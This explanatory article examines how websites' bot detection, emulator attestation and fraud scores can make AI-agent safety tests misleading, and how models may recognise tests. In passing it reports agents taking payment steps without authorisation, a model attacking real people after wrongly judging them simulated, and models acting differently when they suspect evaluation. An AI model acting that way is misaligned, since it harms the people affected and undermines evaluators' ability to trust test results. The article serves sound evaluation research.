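# When software detects that an AI agent is being tested and responds differently

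## What does it mean for software to detect a test of an AI agent?

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools, a browser or a device to complete a task, such as booking a flight or paying a bill. Developers and outside researchers test agents for harmful behaviour, often on websites, in phone apps or on simulated computers. Much of the software that agents use there checks whether visitors are automated, and it may block, slow or mislead those it classifies as automated. The test can then measure how the software reacts to the test setup instead of how the agent behaves with real users.

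Suppose a tester wants to know whether an agent will help with payment fraud. The tester starts a browser on a rented cloud server, gives the agent control of it, and tells the agent to buy a gift card with someone else's card details. When the agent opens the shop's page, the shop's security software classifies the browser as automated and returns an error. The agent reports that it could not load the shop, the run ends, and the log contains no purchase. A grader who looks only for completed fraud will mark the run as harmless, but the agent never declined the task. It was blocked before it reached the checkout, where it would have had to pay or refuse.

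HUMAN Security, a company that sells bot defences, described a real incident that resembles this one, although nobody was running a test. Over two days an AI agent added payment cards eleven times and tried six times to complete a payment. The company's software blocked every card payment. The agent then turned to loyalty points and completed the purchase with those. An observer who stopped counting at the last blocked card would have recorded no purchase at all. (The company read the timing of the attempts as a mix of human prompting and automated execution, so some of the persistence may belong to the person behind the agent.)

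The obstacle can also be on the tester's side. hCaptcha, another vendor, tried browser agents on abusive tasks, and its testers reported that Google's Gemini Computer Use was willing to make unauthorised account changes and take payment steps. When something stopped the agent, it was a limit in its tools, not a refusal. Both companies sell protection against such agents and have a reason to stress the danger. Still, whoever does the counting, a count of completed harms doesn't distinguish an agent that refused from one that something else stopped.

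### The tester, the harness and the site owner

The tester sets the task and judges the result. The tester runs the agent with a harness, which is the software, machine, accounts and network connection the agent works through. The environment is everything the agent acts on, such as websites, apps, accounts and servers. A live test uses real public services or physical devices with real apps. Much of the environment in a live test belongs to site owners who usually do not know a test is under way.

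Those owners may never have made a decision about AI agents either. Many of them get their bot detection, the checks that separate automated visitors from people, from the network company that delivers their pages. Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026), in *Detecting Bot Detection*, note that Cloudflare, the largest such company in their data, turns on bot management by default for free plans. A small shop can therefore block a tester's browser because of a setting its owner has never looked at.

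Bot detection software recognises a kind of visitor largely by its fingerprint, a set of device, network or behavioural traits. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) recorded these traits on a website built for the study. Seven AI browsing agents and a group of people used the site to book flights, shop and take part in a forum. Browser traits did little to distinguish agents that shared them, but typing, scrolling and mouse movement worked much better. A classifier trained on the recorded traits detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's commercial product detected one. Many agent tests therefore probably go unnoticed today, but that could change between one test and its repetition if a vendor adopted similar behavioural checks.

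The network connection also matters, so two testers with the same agent and the same list of sites may be testing in different environments. In *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (2026), researchers ran scrapers and web agents from university addresses against sites protected by various defences. They believe the good reputation of those addresses kept some defences from triggering, even though several of the tools openly identified themselves as automation. Gundelach and colleagues worked from a commercial data centre and warned that this choice affects how often sites block a visitor.

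Phone apps usually detect a test from the device they are running on. Testers often run apps on emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone or computer, because one server can host many of them. An app that checks its device may respond differently on an emulator than on a customer's phone.

Some testers avoid other people's bot defences by running their own replica of a website or app. For *Scamlexity*, researchers at the security company Guardio used a fake Walmart shop and told the agent in Comet, an AI browser, to buy an Apple Watch. The agent put the watch in the cart and filled in the saved address and card details without asking for confirmation. No retailer's bot detection blocked the agent, so the test reached the point where it had to decide whether to enter the payment details. However, *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) points out that mock websites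 offer few interface designs and a narrow range of interactions, which makes it doubtful how well results from them generalise. Live sites offer the full range but also have defences. The same researchers found that Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary intermittently deny access or present a CAPTCHA, a check that is supposed to be easy for a person and hard for a program.

### Four responses to a suspected test

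Detecting an automated visitor and acting on the detection are separate steps. Gundelach and colleagues visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser configurations. On 46% of the sites for which they could record script activity, they found at least one check whose only use is to detect automation. Yet only 7% to 15% of sites blocked the browser, depending on the configuration. Part of the difference is due to sites that only monitor automated visitors. Edgecast's *Bot Manager* manual, for example, describes an alert mode that notifies the site owner without affecting the visitor's traffic. An agent receives differential treatment when the environment responds differently because it recognises automation, an emulator or a test account.

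The bluntest form is to refuse access. In Edgecast's block mode, the software drops the request and returns error 403, the standard web code for "forbidden". A tester who logs network responses will see the code, but the reason for it is harder to find. In the study by Gundelach and colleagues, 110 sites on the network of Akamai, another large delivery company, blocked at least one of the browsers tested, and 103 of those sites sent a page with no vendor's signature on it. A researcher who receives such a page cannot easily tell bot detection from a server fault.

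A site can instead add a challenge. The familiar kind is a CAPTCHA, which is visible in a screenshot. Other challenges involve no puzzle. Edgecast's version sends the browser a script that it must solve within a few seconds. A browser that succeeds gets the page and a cookie that exempts it from further challenges until the cookie expires. Only a detailed network log would show that exchange. Because of the cookie, an agent may face a challenge on its first run but not on its fifth in the same browser session. Akkil and colleagues found that some published evaluations count a CAPTCHA as the agent's failure, while others do not mention CAPTCHAs.

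Quiet degradation leaves much less evidence. Akamai's *Bot Manager* page advertises responses that go beyond simple blocking because blocks "tip-off bots". A site owner can slow automated visitors down at busy times, or give them a stored copy of a page instead of the live one. Akamai recommends this even for harmless bots, to keep the site fast for customers. The agent's log will show that the page loaded successfully. If the stored copy shows an old price or an item that has since sold out, the agent may make a purchase that looks like its own mistake. A tester could detect the delay from response times, but would need to compare the page with an ordinary visitor's copy to notice that the content was old.

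Finally, the site can show different content. DataDome, a bot-detection vendor, offers a custom response that labels a suspected bot's request and lets it through. The site's server reads the label, and the owner decides what to do with it. DataDome's manual suggests hiding some data or sending alternate content. Cloaking, which means serving different versions of a page to different visitors, can work this way. The status codes don't reveal the change, and the page may look normal in a screenshot.

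Gundelach and colleagues counted only explicit error responses, so their 7% to 15% leaves out degraded service and altered content and can't be read as the full extent of differential treatment on those sites. Researchers often overlook even explicit blocking. The same team surveyed 81 papers that used automated browsers, all from leading security, privacy and web measurement venues, and found that 83% did not discuss blocking at all and only 5% gave a blocking rate. Those papers concern web measurement, not agent safety, but the two fields use some of the same browser automation tools.

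A site's response can also change over time. Akamai's *Handle adversarial bots* guide advises owners to start by monitoring, adjust the settings until they trust them, and then deny, challenge or "tarpit" the visitor (answer it extremely slowly). An agent tested before and after the switch would get different scores even if the agent itself hadn't changed.

### Why these checks exist

Almost none of this detection software is aimed at evaluators. Akamai's *Bot Manager product brief* lists the abuses the company wanted to stop: bots that grab stock before customers can buy it, attacks that try stolen passwords in bulk, theft of loyalty points and gift cards, and traffic meant to slow a site down. Gundelach and colleagues likewise name password attacks and scraping, the automated copying of a site's content, as the reasons for these defences. They describe blocking researchers as a side effect,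 which they expect to grow because vendors now also sell protection against AI companies' scrapers. Game studios check for automation to stop cheating. Malware is the clearest exception, because some of it is written to detect analysts.

Even when blocking is a side effect, it biases a test in a systematic way. Gundelach and colleagues found that the company delivering a site's pages predicted blocking far better than the site's popularity did, so a tester who drops the blocked sites and reports on the rest is not using a random sample of the web. The software also mistakes some ordinary customers for bots, a problem Akamai tells site owners to watch for in its guide.

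### Evaluation awareness is a separate problem

The model may also suspect a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as an AI system's ability to recognise when it is being tested, whether it states this in its output or only represents it internally. This differs from differential treatment, which happens in the site's software and would affect even a simple scripted browser with no AI model behind it. Because evaluation awareness happens in the model, it can arise on a replica that contains no bot detection.

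It is now very common for AI models to detect tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests models before their release. According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article on the institute's findings, gives a more explicit example, in which Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

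A model can consider that it is being tested without acting on that possibility. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, which cheema discusses, used a stricter measure, with a judge scoring each transcript on whether internal signs of test awareness connected to a concrete choice by the model. 43% of transcripts met that standard, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about which way those choices went, or how far.

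Other evidence on that point is mixed. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved well only when watched. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Correct and incorrect descriptions of the evaluation's purpose changed the results considerably, in opposite directions. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, got a different result in a small experiment presented as tentative. On a task with a tempting shortcut, Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt stated that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1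 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The added sentence also hints at what the benchmark measures, so the two findings may conflict less than they seem.

A model's suspicion can also be wrong. During a cyber evaluation at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated.

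The two problems are distinct but can share a cause. An account with no history may trigger a shop's fraud checks, and the model may also take it as a sign of a test. One problem may also set off the other, though the evidence for this is thin so far. A commenter on the forum post *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating* observed that models tend to mention being tested when a tool returns an error or something else unexpected happens, in real use as well as in simulation. If that holds generally, a site that blocks an agent could also prompt the model to suspect a test, and both the block and the suspicion would affect the rest of the run.

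### When a measured rate predicts deployment

The paper behind that forum post, *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, warns that traditional test results may not correlate well with what models do once people use them, and gives evaluation awareness as one reason. Differential treatment is another possible reason, and a better-behaved model would not remove it. A rate of harm measured in a test predicts the rate in deployment if the same behaviour occurs at a similar rate there.

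A block does not by itself show whether the test result applies to customers' agents, because some of those also run in cloud browsers. If they meet the same error page at the same shop, the harmless outcome of the gift card test may well carry over while the shop keeps its defences. But other customers may run an agent in their own browser at home, signed in to an account with years of orders. The shop might let that agent through to the checkout, and the test does not show what the agent would do there.

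## How do websites tell an AI agent from a person, and what do they do then?

Whether the shop lets that home browser through depends on what its software can observe: the name the visitor gives, the network the connection comes from, the browser's traits, and how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the pointer.

A website can identify an AI agent most easily by the name it gives. Browsers and bots send a short description of themselves with every request, and some AI companies include their bot's name in it or publish the network addresses the bot uses. Some agents also sign their requests, which makes the name hard to forge. A site can then refuse visitors by name. Southern (2026), in *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers*, reports that Reuters and Time now block AI bots by default and admit only crawlers on an approved list. Crawlers collect pages and don't carry out tasks,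 but the same rule can stop any agent that gives its name. Giving a name is voluntary, so sites also collect evidence that doesn't depend on the visitor's cooperation.

A network address often shows whether a connection comes from a home, a university or a data centre, and commercial services rate addresses by past abuse. The way a browser opens an encrypted connection also varies with its software. A site has this evidence before it sends a page. The site usually has to run a script on the page to read browser traits such as screen size or installed fonts. Behaviour takes longest to collect because the visitor has to act first.

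### What FP-Agent measured

FP-Agent, a May 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, compared browser traits with behaviour. The researchers gave every visitor a separate copy of their website at a random address to keep stray crawlers out of the recordings. They tested OpenAI's Atlas browser and ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Meta's Manus, and two open-source agents, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent ran 1,000 trials, split across flight booking, shopping and a forum discussion. ChatGPT Agent and Manus ran in the cloud, and the other five ran on the researchers' machines. For comparison, 56 undergraduates did each task three times on their own computers.

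The researchers extracted 418 browser features and 50 behavioural features from each session. They trained a classifier on 80% of the sessions, then used it to label each of the remaining 20% as a person or one of the seven agents.

They report the results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of sessions attributed to an agent that actually came from it, and recall is the share of that agent's sessions that the classifier finds. The formula is F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), so a low value of either lowers the score, and a perfect classifier scores 1. If a classifier attributes 100 sessions to Comet, 90 of them correctly, and Comet produced 120 sessions in all, precision is 0.90, recall is 0.75 and F1 is about 0.82. When there are several kinds of visitor, researchers usually report the average F1 across all of them.

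The FP-Agent classifier also reached an F1 of 0.82 using browser traits alone. It reached 0.999 using behaviour alone, and it made no mistakes on the test sessions when it used both.

When the classifier relied on browser traits, it failed mainly on Atlas, Browser Use and Claude for Chrome, which produced identical fingerprints on the same Mac. It attributed that fingerprint to Atlas, the agent that had produced it most often in the training data. No agent shared a fingerprint with a person, but the people were students using their own computers, and the agents ran on other machines. Wang and colleagues warn that this separation may not hold in practice. A customer's agent may well run on the same computer the customer browses with.

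Behaviour worked better because it depends less on the computer. People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any of the agents. They also moved the pointer in a continuous path, while the agents' pointers appeared directly at the spot where they clicked. Each agent also has its own way of filling in a field or moving down a page.

However, the 0.999 applies to tasks the classifier had already seen. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the F1 score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. With browser traits added, it stayed between 0.93 and 0.97. Browser traits don't change when the page does, so they are more useful than their score of 0.82 suggests.

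The sample was also narrow. The researchers used only three computers for the local agents, and all the people were students at one university. On a shop's website, a classifier trained on these students would probably mistake some customers for agents because their password managers fill in forms for them. The classifier also always assigns one of eight labels, none of which is for an agent missing from its training data. The agents change too. ChatGPT Agent produced several browser fingerprints during the study, which the researchers attributed to updates.

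Wang and colleagues used Cloudflare's free bot management, turned on both of its settings against AI bots, and sent each agent to do the three tasks. Only Manus failed to complete them. Manus appears in Cloudflare's public directory of verified bots, so the researchers think Cloudflare blocked it because it identified itself. Cloudflare also stopped some requests from the servers of Anthropic, Perplexity and OpenAI, but those companies' agents still finished the tasks. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well Cloudflare detects an agent from its traits, and the test didn't cover its paid products. A safety test on such a site could go wrong. If the task had been harmful, Manus would have had the best score because it had identified itself.

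### Adding the network connection

Two other studies from 2026 added evidence from the network. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* trained a classifier on about 1,370 visits by six AI agents, several older automation tools and the researchers themselves. It used only data that a site can collect from a single visit, excluding behaviour. In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) recorded the connection, the headers that a browser sends with each request, the timing of requests, and behaviour. They ran six agents 30 times each through seven test pages and compared them with 30 people and three traditional crawlers.

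The table gives the F1 scores by type of evidence. A dash means that the study has no separate score for it.

| Study | Network address | Connection set-up | Browser traits | Behaviour | All combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | – | – | 0.82 | 0.999 | 1.00 |
| *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.93 | – | 0.99 |
| Kang and colleagues | – | 0.74 | 0.79 (request headers only) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

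The scores are not strictly comparable because each study had a different set of agents to tell apart. The browser score of 0.93 may be higher than FP-Agent's 0.82 because more of that study's agents ran in the cloud, each with a distinctive set-up, whereas three of the FP-Agent products shared a fingerprint. All three studies scored close to perfect when they combined their evidence, but network evidence alone was never enough. The agents from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had almost identical connections and headers, so Kang and colleagues could not pick out Google's Gemini agent at all from these and needed behaviour to tell the three apart.

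In both of the newer studies, the human visits came from researchers' laptops, so a classifier could score well on "person" by recognising the laptop. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* used the researchers' own two laptops, while Kang and colleagues had all 30 participants use a researcher's laptop to keep their network addresses private. To test for this effect, Kang and colleagues removed the features that might reveal the source of a visit. The average score for the connection fell only from 0.74 to 0.71, but the score for recognising people from their connection fell from 0.97 to 0.84, so the laptop had probably helped.

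The perfect score for behaviour also has a partly simple explanation. The features record which pages a visitor opened, and four of the six agents skipped the last page in all 30 runs, which must have made those four easier to tell from the other two.

These research classifiers choose among a short list of known visitors, which is easier than identifying visitors to a live shop. They show that visitors leave enough evidence to be told apart, but not that commercial sites use it. If sites did use it, they could change how they treat an agent partway through a session. In Kang and colleagues' study, the combined F1 passed 0.6 after three requests and rose as behaviour accumulated. Wang and colleagues found that their combined classifier stopped improving after about a minute, and they mention blocking a visitor during an active session as one possible use. A shop could let an agent browse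 and search normally, then stop it at the checkout, so checking only that the home page loads would not rule this out.

### Identifying the model

A site may also be able to tell which AI model is operating the browser. Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026), in *Known By Their Actions*, gave 14 models the same harness and the same 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon. A script in each page recorded clicks, scrolls, key presses and their timing. The researchers excluded network addresses and browser traits, which would have been the same for every model.

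The best classifier averaged an F1 of 0.73 to 0.79, depending on the set of tasks, compared with about 0.07 for guessing. It identified ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite best, with an F1 of 0.96 on one set. Timing was the most useful evidence, especially how long a model paused before acting and how much the pauses varied. More capable models were neither easier nor harder to identify. The classifier needed a fairly long visit, since its average score was 0.27 after ten recorded events and 0.72 after a hundred. It was still difficult to tell when a visiting model was missing from the training data.

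The result depends heavily on the harness. Lugoloobi and colleagues repeated the experiment with six of the models in a second harness, Browser Use. A classifier trained and tested on the same harness scored about 0.8. When they trained it on one harness and tested it on the other, the score fell to between 0.10 and 0.21, roughly the level of guessing among six models. Training on sessions from both harnesses raised it to between 0.74 and 0.81. Changing the website lowered scores similarly, to 0.26 and 0.30, when they trained on Wikipedia and tested on Amazon or the reverse.

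A site that can identify which model is visiting can block one and admit another, so a comparison of two models on the same live site may not hold everything else constant. One model might complete fewer harmful purchases only because the site blocked it. Lugoloobi and colleagues expect site owners to refuse particular models for cost, legal or competitive reasons, or to give them altered pages. They don't report any site that already does so, and for now this is a smaller worry than differences between machines.

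### A test server and a customer's laptop

The browser traits in FP-Agent came largely from the computer rather than the agent. With one exception, agents that ran locally kept the same fingerprint on the same machine, and the number of fingerprints per agent closely matched the number of systems it was tested on. Manus, which ran in the cloud, showed the same kind of remote machine in almost every trial. Kang and colleagues similarly found that their agents' connections fell into two groups by the browser's preferred encryption method, which they attribute to the host machine.

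A cloud server is also easier to recognise than a home computer. *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* found that the agents it ran in the cloud had uniform set-ups that few other visitors shared. Agents on a user's own machine had that machine's network address, and their connections often looked the same as connections from people's browsers. Some agents, such as Claude for Chrome, can also use the cookies already in the user's browser, so a shop may recognise a returning customer. Other agents, like many test harnesses, start every session with an empty browser.

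The same model can therefore visit the same shop with a different address, different browser traits and a different history, depending on who runs it. It is much less clear how often this changes the site's response. According to *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, one of Cloudflare's free defences blocked only traffic from known data centres, so it could block a tester on a cloud server but not a customer at home. But when the researchers ran Browser Use with the same Claude model on their own computers and in the provider's cloud, the outcome matched on all nine protected sites. This comparison covers only one agent, and only about 2% of Browser Use's cloud connections came from addresses that a reputation service classed as data-centre addresses, so an ordinary rented server might have fared worse.

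An agent's network address changes between a test server and a customer's laptop, but its behaviour can stay the same. If more sites adopt behavioural checks, they may treat the two more similarly, because they could recognise the agent on both. This would help only if testers use the same product as customers. Many testers instead connect a model to their own harness, and results from Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that this changes the model's behaviour on the page enough to make it look like a different visitor.

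### What sites did in autumn 2026

In October 2026, The Verge reported that well-known websites were blocking users' agents from Meta, xAI, OpenAI and a company called Instinct. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) quotes the report at length. Some of these blocks are company policy. Yelp told TechCrunch that it admits agents only through its paid data licensing programme. JPMorgan Chase and Charles Schwab confirmed they keep agents out of customers' accounts for security reasons. Amazon blocked Muse, Meta's assistant, and said its "continued access" broke the site's policies. Users reported that agents from xAI, OpenAI and Instinct could not use Amazon either.

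A site's reasons for blocking agents help a tester predict which actions it is likely to stop. According to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026), a Ukrainian news article, JPMorgan's chief financial officer, Jeremy Barnum, said that some agents transfer money by using shared login details and reading the screen, which he called unsafe. He added that customers who share their login details may be liable for what the agent does. Sites also have commercial reasons. eBay's rules forbid unauthorised agents that buy on a user's behalf, and Amazon restricts other companies' shopping agents while offering its own.

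Other blocks are accidental. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why Some Websites Are Blocking AI Agents From Accessing The Web* that sites may mistake agents for scrapers. For example, Walmart has a partnership with Meta that allows Muse to shop on its site, but InternetUA reports that Muse still ran into Walmart's checks for human visitors. Walmart says it did not design these checks to stop the assistant. Zillow, the property site, also acknowledged that its protection against scraping sometimes blocks agents it permits.

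Outsiders often have trouble telling whether a website blocked an agent deliberately. The Verge reported that Delta Air Lines was preventing agents from booking tickets. According to InternetUA, Delta told TechCrunch only that it has no integration for bookings by outside agents, and did not confirm deliberately blocking any particular tool. The Verge also mentioned users who said Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents. Either company may have changed its policy, or a routine update to its bot detection may have blocked the agents.

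Since 15 September 2026, Cloudflare's default settings for new sites have blocked agents and bots that collect training data on pages with advertisements, but allowed search engines' crawlers. Site owners can change these settings. Until they do, an agent may be able to use some pages of a site but not others, depending on which have advertisements.

A site that refuses all agents on purpose is more likely to block them in deployment too than one that blocks them by accident, because it may correct an accidental block. But even a bank that refuses all agents has to recognise them first, and it may miss some that run on a customer's own computer.

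Policies also change quickly, and they can apply to one product but not another. Amazon is suing Perplexity over its Comet browser. In August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary order against Perplexity, but the main dispute was still open in early November. Gap, Sephora and Best Buy, however, joined Walmart in letting Muse shop on their sites. A tester who runs Meta's model in a separate harness may not get the access those retailers promised to Muse. The tester could then record a harmless failure at a shop where the real product can complete a purchase.

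Shopify, whose software runs many online shops, lets compatible agents change the details of a purchase and submit the order once the buyer has confirmed it, InternetUA reports. If the purchase needs a further identity check, control returns to the user. A customer might complete the check and let the agent continue, but an automated test may have no user to take over, in which case the run would stop.

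## How do phone apps and anti-fraud systems react to emulators and test accounts?

An app installed on a phone can usually learn more about the device than a website can. On Android phones, the app's developer can also ask Google whether the device is genuine. This is a problem for testing phone agents, because many tests run on emulators, which Google's check can detect.

### Why testers use emulators

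Testers can reset an emulator, copy it and inspect its contents. *MobileSafetyBench* (Lee, Hahm and colleagues, 2024) used these features to test whether agents cause harm when they control a phone. For each task, the researchers set up an emulated Pixel 7 in a chosen state, such as with a particular photo in storage. After the agent finished, a program examined its actions, the system settings, the stored files and the apps' databases to establish what it had done.

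Testers can run many tasks at once by copying sandboxes, which are isolated environments that they can reset. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a system at the Chinese company Alibaba that runs up to 10,000 sandboxes in parallel, including software versions of phones, computers and browsers. By comparison, the same researchers have more than 100 physical phones.

Physical phones are also harder to reset. *MobileBench-OL* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used them for 1,080 tasks in Chinese apps. After each round of testing, an agent carries out 255 clean-up tasks, such as emptying a shopping cart. People who checked the results found that 92% to 97% of the clean-ups had succeeded, depending on the group of tasks. Some changes can't be reversed. An agent that has done an app's daily sign-in can't do it again until the next day, so the researchers also accept a "Signed in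 today" message as success.

### How an app checks the device

Emulators, which imitate phones cheaply, are also useful for fraud. Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API* describes attackers who use bots to automate attacks from emulators, and it lists emulated environments among the risks developers can detect with the service. Banks and payment companies can use this information against fraud, and social networks can use it against fake accounts. The German interior ministry (BMI) covers the same service in its guidelines for developers of a digital identity wallet.

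Play Integrity is Google's form of device attestation, a signed statement, requested by an app, about whether a device and its software are genuine. Google's *Make a standard API request* sets out how it works. If a banking app used it to protect a transfer, the steps would be:

1. When the app starts, it contacts Google Play, which stores part of the device's assessment so that later checks are quick.
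2. When the user orders the transfer, the app computes a hash of the request. This is a short code that would change if anyone altered the amount or the recipient.
3. The app sends the hash to Google Play and receives a signed and encrypted token.
4. The app passes the token to the bank's server.
5. The bank's server sends the token to Google, which decrypts it, verifies it and returns the verdict.
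6. The bank's server checks that the hash matches the transfer, decides what to allow, and sends its decision to the app.

The bank decides how to handle a transfer after receiving Google's verdict, so two banks can treat the same emulator differently. Requesting a verdict takes a few hundred milliseconds on average and can happen without showing anything on the screen, so a tester who records only screenshots may not know it happened.

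The verdict covers the device, the app and the user's licence for the app. According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, a genuine, certified Android device receives a label confirming this, but an emulator that fails Google's checks or a phone that shows signs of attack does not. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* adds that the label has required proof from the hardware on those devices since May 2025. Google also has a label for approved virtual devices, but currently limits it to Google Play Games on PC. A banking app on an ordinary test emulator will therefore probably get no label.

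The missing label can affect the rest of the verdict. If Google doesn't trust the device enough, it may not evaluate whether the app is an unmodified copy or whether the user got it from Google Play. The bank could then receive an almost empty verdict even though the tester installed the correct app and signed in properly.

Google suggests four responses: allow the action, allow it with limits, allow it with limits after a CAPTCHA, or deny it. It also advises developers to challenge suspicious visitors before valuable or sensitive actions instead of shutting them out of the app. So an agent on an emulator might be able to open a banking app and read the balance, but not send money. As in the gift card test, the missing payment would not mean that the agent had refused to make it.

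Google also recommends that developers first collect verdicts without acting on them, to see how many existing users would be affected. Akamai gives website owners similar advice. In both cases, a test result may change once the developer or website owner starts acting on what the system detects.

### Why a physical phone may not be enough

A physical phone can get the device label that an emulator lacks, but other parts of its verdict may still differ from those for a customer's phone. Testers often install apps from files to keep the version fixed, and Google gives installing an app from outside its store as an example of when a user has no licence. The app's server might treat that user differently even though the phone is genuine.

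Developers can also ask Google whether other apps on the phone could view the screen or control the device. This access is useful for fraud, but an agent that runs as an app may need it too. Google exempts accessibility tools it has verified. Google (2025) describes ready-made prompts that ask the user to close potentially risky apps. If the agent is one of those apps, the user may have to close it to continue.

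Many test harnesses instead control the phone from a connected computer. The same model could therefore receive a different verdict in a test than in a product installed on a customer's phone. In this case, the test might overstate what the agent can do, because the app would block the product but not the harness.

Even a prompt that an agent could safely dismiss may end its run. Wu and colleagues tested agents with four kinds of artificial disturbance, including repeated actions, slow pages and pop-ups. Their best agent, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 42% of tasks when pop-ups appeared, compared with about 60% under each of the other disturbances. The pop-ups were advertisements, permission requests and the like rather than security prompts, but an agent has to handle both in the same way, by reading the message and finding the right button.

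### Account history and fraud scores

Apps may also assess the account. Play Integrity's account check covers only whether the user obtained the app from Google Play. For a wider assessment, companies can use fraud scores, which estimate the likelihood that an action is fraudulent. Google sells reCAPTCHA Enterprise for mobile, which produces such scores from Play Integrity results and information about the network and the app.

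A company has little evidence that a new account with no purchases belongs to a genuine customer. It could limit the account to small payments or ask for more proof of identity. Test accounts are often new, so they may face these restrictions. However, Google leaves such rules to each company, and outsiders can't easily tell how much an account's age counts.

Even if a tester resets a phone and opens a new account before every run, the runs may not be independent, because an app can still recognise the phone. Google's device recall feature, which is still in beta, lets a developer store three yes-or-no values for each device, and these remain even if someone reinstalls the app or resets the phone. Google suggests using them to record whether the device has already created an account, used a free trial or been involved in serious abuse.

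Repeating a test can cause a similar problem. Developers can ask Google how often their app has recently requested verdicts on a device. An unusually high number may indicate automated traffic, so a phone that repeats one payment task all day could look like part of an attack. The app might then treat the fiftieth run differently from the first, and the tester could mistake this for a change in the agent's behaviour.

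Researchers at the phone maker Xiaomi found that a test phone could lose its login, trigger an app's risk controls or enter a cooling-off period at any time (*Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report*, 2026). They built a scheduling system in which each phone requests a task only when its apps and accounts are ready. Staff can also take control of a phone remotely to restore an expired login or deal with a verification page.

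Wu and colleagues used real, verified accounts to get authentic behaviour from the apps, but they say other researchers can log in with any account without affecting the results. This may be true of their benchmark, where many tasks involve searching or changing a setting, and one delivery task tells the agent to stop before submitting the order. But it would be risky to assume this of a test in which the agent has to pay.

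### What developers found on physical phones

Wu and colleagues ran their benchmark on three physical phones because, they say, emulators often fail to run real apps stably or support account login, and may crash. An app can crash on an emulator because the two are incompatible, so these problems don't show that the apps detected the emulators.

Xiaomi's researchers report that mainstream commercial apps commonly check for emulators, which prevents many of them from running reliably on one. The researchers use sandboxes for apps that run stably there and have fairly mild account checks. They use physical phones for apps that depend on a real device, network or account.

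Researchers at vivo, another phone maker, went further and collected all their phone-use data on physical devices. The *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026) explains that sandboxes can't reproduce the CAPTCHAs, account problems and pop-up advertisements that agents meet in real use. It acknowledges that this approach is slow and expensive, and that the results are difficult to verify.

| Project | Physical devices | Use of emulators or other sandboxes |
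|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 3 phones | None in the benchmark |
| *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* | Hundreds of phones and dozens of tablets | Hundreds of sandboxes for apps that run stably in them |
| *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* | Hundreds of phones | An emulator benchmark for comparison, but none in training |
| *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* | More than 100 devices | Up to 10,000 sandboxes for training and testing |

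These projects all point to a real difficulty with emulators, but their scores don't measure its size. Xiaomi's agent completed 72.0% of tasks on its real-device benchmark and 78.9% on AndroidWorld, a public benchmark that uses an emulator. vivo's agent scored 87.4 on vivo's own benchmark and 84.9 on AndroidWorld. Alibaba's agent scored 92.2% on physical phones and 82.1% on a sandbox benchmark. The two scores in each pair come from different tasks, so the gap may have little to do with the device.

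Some models' scores changed much more than others. In Alibaba's tests, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from 58.1% in the sandbox to 86.2% on physical phones, while the specialised agent GUI-Owl-1.5 fell from 43.9% to 32.4%. Rankings on one benchmark may therefore be a poor guide to rankings on the other, although the changes could also be due to the different tasks and apps. To isolate the effect of the emulator, researchers would have to run the same tasks in the same apps on both kinds of device. They can't do this with apps that won't start on an emulator, which are the apps where the comparison matters most.

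The physical-phone tests mostly use Chinese apps. Google's app store isn't available in mainland China, so those apps probably use checks other than the ones Google documents. Google explains how apps outside mainland China could detect an emulator, but not what share of banking apps do so or how strictly they respond.

### Separating a blocked agent from a failed one

Even on a physical phone, an agent can fail because of environment errors such as CAPTCHAs, expired logins, network failures and unavailable services. Alibaba's MobileWorld-Real, a benchmark of 409 tasks in 104 apps, is designed to separate these errors from the agent's own mistakes. Five AI judges examine each run's screenshots and actions, then decide by majority vote whether it was a pass, an agent failure or an environment error.

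The researchers report environment errors separately and leave them out of the success rate, which is passes / (passes + agent failures). To check the judges, they compared the judges' labels with those of human reviewers on 666 runs, and the labels agreed on 618 (92.8%).

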